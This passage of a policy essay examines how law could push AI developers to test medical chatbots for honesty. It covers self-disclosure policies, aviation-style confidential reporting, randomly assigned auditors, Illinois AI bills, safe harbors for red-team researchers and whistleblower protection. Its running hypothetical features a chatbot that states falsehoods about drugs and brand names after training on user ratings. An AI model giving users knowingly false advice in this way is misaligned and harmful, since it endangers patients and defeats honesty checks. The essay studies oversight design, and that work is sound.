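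The policy would also need changes to suit honesty testing. It excludes violations that caused serious harm, so the chatbot company would get no credit once its advice had put somebody in the hospital, which is when it has most reason to fear a test. It also doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits. And according to EHS Daily Advisor, a violation doesn't qualify if the company found it through monitoring that the law already required. If a legislature required honesty evaluations and copied this condition, companies would have a reason to make those evaluations weak.

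The rule for when the 21 days begin is worth copying unchanged. They begin when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that there may be a violation, so the engineer's preliminary results could start the period even if the managers refused to read them.

### Reports that can't be used for punishment

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, pilots at another airline had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding. They told their company, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

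The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential system for reporting such mistakes. Pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licenses, so since 1976 NASA has run the system and removed names from the reports. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

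People have filed more than two million reports, but the system's effect on safety is hard to separate from the effects of better aircraft and training. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people made it without reporting it.

Congress gave hospitals a similar protection in 2005. Analyses that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organization generally can't be used as evidence in court, though ordinary medical records can. In 2019, the inspector general of the U.S. health department reported that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with such an organization, and that 80 percent of those thought its feedback had helped prevent further harm. The second figure reflects the hospitals' own opinion, and nobody counted the injuries avoided.

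For AI, Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymized incident database at NIST, the U.S. standards agency, modeled on NASA's system. They would also require companies to disclose severe incidents. They cite the Closed Claims Project as a precedent for sharing. It pooled data from medical malpractice claims and developed better practices that helped sharply reduce deaths.

If another developer had reported to such a database that training on users' ratings made its chatbot lie about brand names, the chatbot company would know what to test for. But somebody has to notice a fault before reporting it. A pilot can see that the plane is at the wrong altitude, whereas a statement the model believes is false looks like any other wrong answer until somebody runs a test. Protected reporting therefore helps more with sharing known faults than with finding new ones.

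### Letting somebody else look

Outside auditors can take the decision whether to investigate away from managers, if they don't depend on those managers for work. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to be audited but chose and paid their own private auditors. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to about half the plants, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

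The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The governor signed it on July 6, after New York had dropped a similar requirement from its own law, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

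These terms are better than Gujarat's original ones, but developers will still choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The audits will also be limited to whether a developer follows its own plan for catastrophic risks, so they needn't cover whether its chatbot lies to patients.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The objection is fair when auditors judge how well a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it is weaker for honesty testing, where an auditor can plant lies and check whether the developer's method detects them.

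The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that reassured the public without testing anything might be sincere, but it would struggle to show that its statements were reasonable. If the same standard applied to claims about a chatbot's honesty, advertising an untested chatbot as trustworthy would be legally risky.

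Independent researchers can find faults that neither the company nor its auditor thought to look for, but companies can make their work difficult. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended the accounts of researchers working in good faith, sometimes without warning or a chance to appeal. The paper concluded from informal discussions with colleagues that some researchers delayed their work, told only a few close contacts what they had found, or chose less sensitive problems to study. These discussions revealed researchers' fears but did not measure how much research those fears prevented.

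Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies commit to two safe harbors for good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualified, or could at least give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Without such a change, access tends to go to people with connections at the company.

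Outside research has drawbacks too. As the earlier calculations showed, waiting for researchers to report a fault might be cheaper for the company than testing for one itself. Researchers who can only question the chatbot would also probably miss some known falsehoods.

Whistleblowers have inside knowledge, and money seems to encourage them to come forward. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41 percent of health care frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act, an employee who exposes a false bill can receive up to 30 percent of the money recovered. The difference may also have other causes. Employees need protection too, because 82 percent of the whistleblowers the researchers could identify said they had been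 fired, had quit under pressure or had been given different responsibilities.

The new Illinois law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only reports of catastrophic risk or of violations of the act, so it wouldn't protect an engineer who told a regulator that a medical chatbot was lying about painkillers.

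Even a well-protected employee can't reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. Managers who fear whistleblowers may also let fewer people see the results, as Sattizahn says Meta did after Haugen's leak. A whistleblower law for honesty testing should therefore protect an employee who reports that managers canceled a test, even if the employee doesn't know what it would have found.

### Immunity in return for a published plan

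Illinois also considered a much broader bargain in 2026. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded the developer of an advanced model from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have contributed to the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

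In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its assessment results. The developer would describe its own tests and thresholds, and the bill set no minimum for either. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, which would have involved more outside scrutiny.

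Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill in April and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a different bill, which became SB 315. Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Fortune that fault typically doesn't matter when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low".

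The companies' positions soon converged. In May, an OpenAI representative told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had supported the bill for other reasons and had been silent about the safe harbor. Her explanation is a little hard to accept, since the liability protection was the bill's central provision and its sponsor had called the bill an initiative of OpenAI. By then both companies had endorsed SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that SB 3444 went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a vote.

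There is a serious argument for protecting developers broadly from liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that expansive liability could end the software industry's dynamism. It suggests exempting developers who follow best practices or submit to a regulator. It also argues that liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes, because managers put such extreme costs out of mind. If so, giving up liability for catastrophes would lose little deterrence, and the public would get published safety plans in exchange. Immunity would also let companies write down their worries without creating evidence for a future plaintiff.

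That argument is weaker for ordinary harm like a damaged liver, where managers can estimate the cost and a lawsuit can change their minds. It also holds only if the conditions are demanding. Suppose a state offered the Illinois bargain for false medical advice. The chatbot company could publish a plan with a few tests it expected to pass, follow it and owe nothing for faults it never looked for. If the company did run an honesty test and the chatbot did badly, it could lose its immunity, because continuing to sell the chatbot might be reckless. The bargain would then work like a knowledge-based rule with the added requirement of filing a plan.

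Narrow protection covers only findings that a company reports and fixes, so publishing a plan isn't enough to qualify. The drawback is uncertainty, because managers must decide whether to test before they know if a fix will work, if a court will think they reported the fault promptly, or if a journalist will get hold of the report. A company that isn't sure it will qualify will give the protection less weight and may still decide not to test. Clear deadlines and a standard for what counts as fixed would help.

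### A rule for honesty testing

A workable rule for medical chatbots could combine narrow protection with a higher cost of ignorance. It might have the following parts:

- A company that tests its chatbot with an approved method, reports a fault within 21 days and fixes it within 90 pays no fine. Injured users can't use the findings in lawsuits over earlier statements.
- The company warns the affected users and pays them a quarter of their losses without a lawsuit. They can still sue for the rest with their own evidence.
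- If the company misses a deadline, the protection ends and its findings become evidence.
- If the company has no adequate test on record, it has to prove that its chatbot's false advice was not a known falehood or did not cause the injury.
- A regulator assigns auditors at random and pays them from a fund that all developers support. The auditors repeat some of the company's tests, and the law protects researchers and employees who report faults or canceled tests.

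The protection should apply to required tests as well as voluntary ones, so that no company gains by running the required ones badly.

To see whether all these parts are necessary, suppose again that the company would owe past victims $20 million, and that the regulator could fine it $20 million and finds one fault in five on its own. Shifting the burden raises the chance of proof from 0.3 to 0.6.

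| Rule | Average cost of not testing | Average cost of testing and fixing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | $8.4 million | $7.0 million | Yes |
| Without the shifted burden of proof | $4.8 million | $7.0 million | No |
| Without the protection from past claims | $8.4 million | $11.5 million | No |
| Without the waiver of the fine | $8.4 million | $13.0 million | No |

With these figures, removing any one of the three stops the company from testing. The table assumes that past victims could prove nothing without the test. If some could, the company would owe them money whether or not it tested, and testing would be a better choice than the table suggests.

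The 25 percent payment is the most disputable part, because people with damaged livers would receive only a fraction of their losses so that the company would look for a fault it arguably should have looked for anyway. A legislature could pay them the rest from the auditors' fund, which would spread the cost among all developers, including careful ones.

Even this rule would fail if testing caused the $10 million launch delay from the earlier example. A regulator could then require every company to run the test before launching a medical chatbot. Since rivals would face the same delay, each company would also lose less business to them while it waited.
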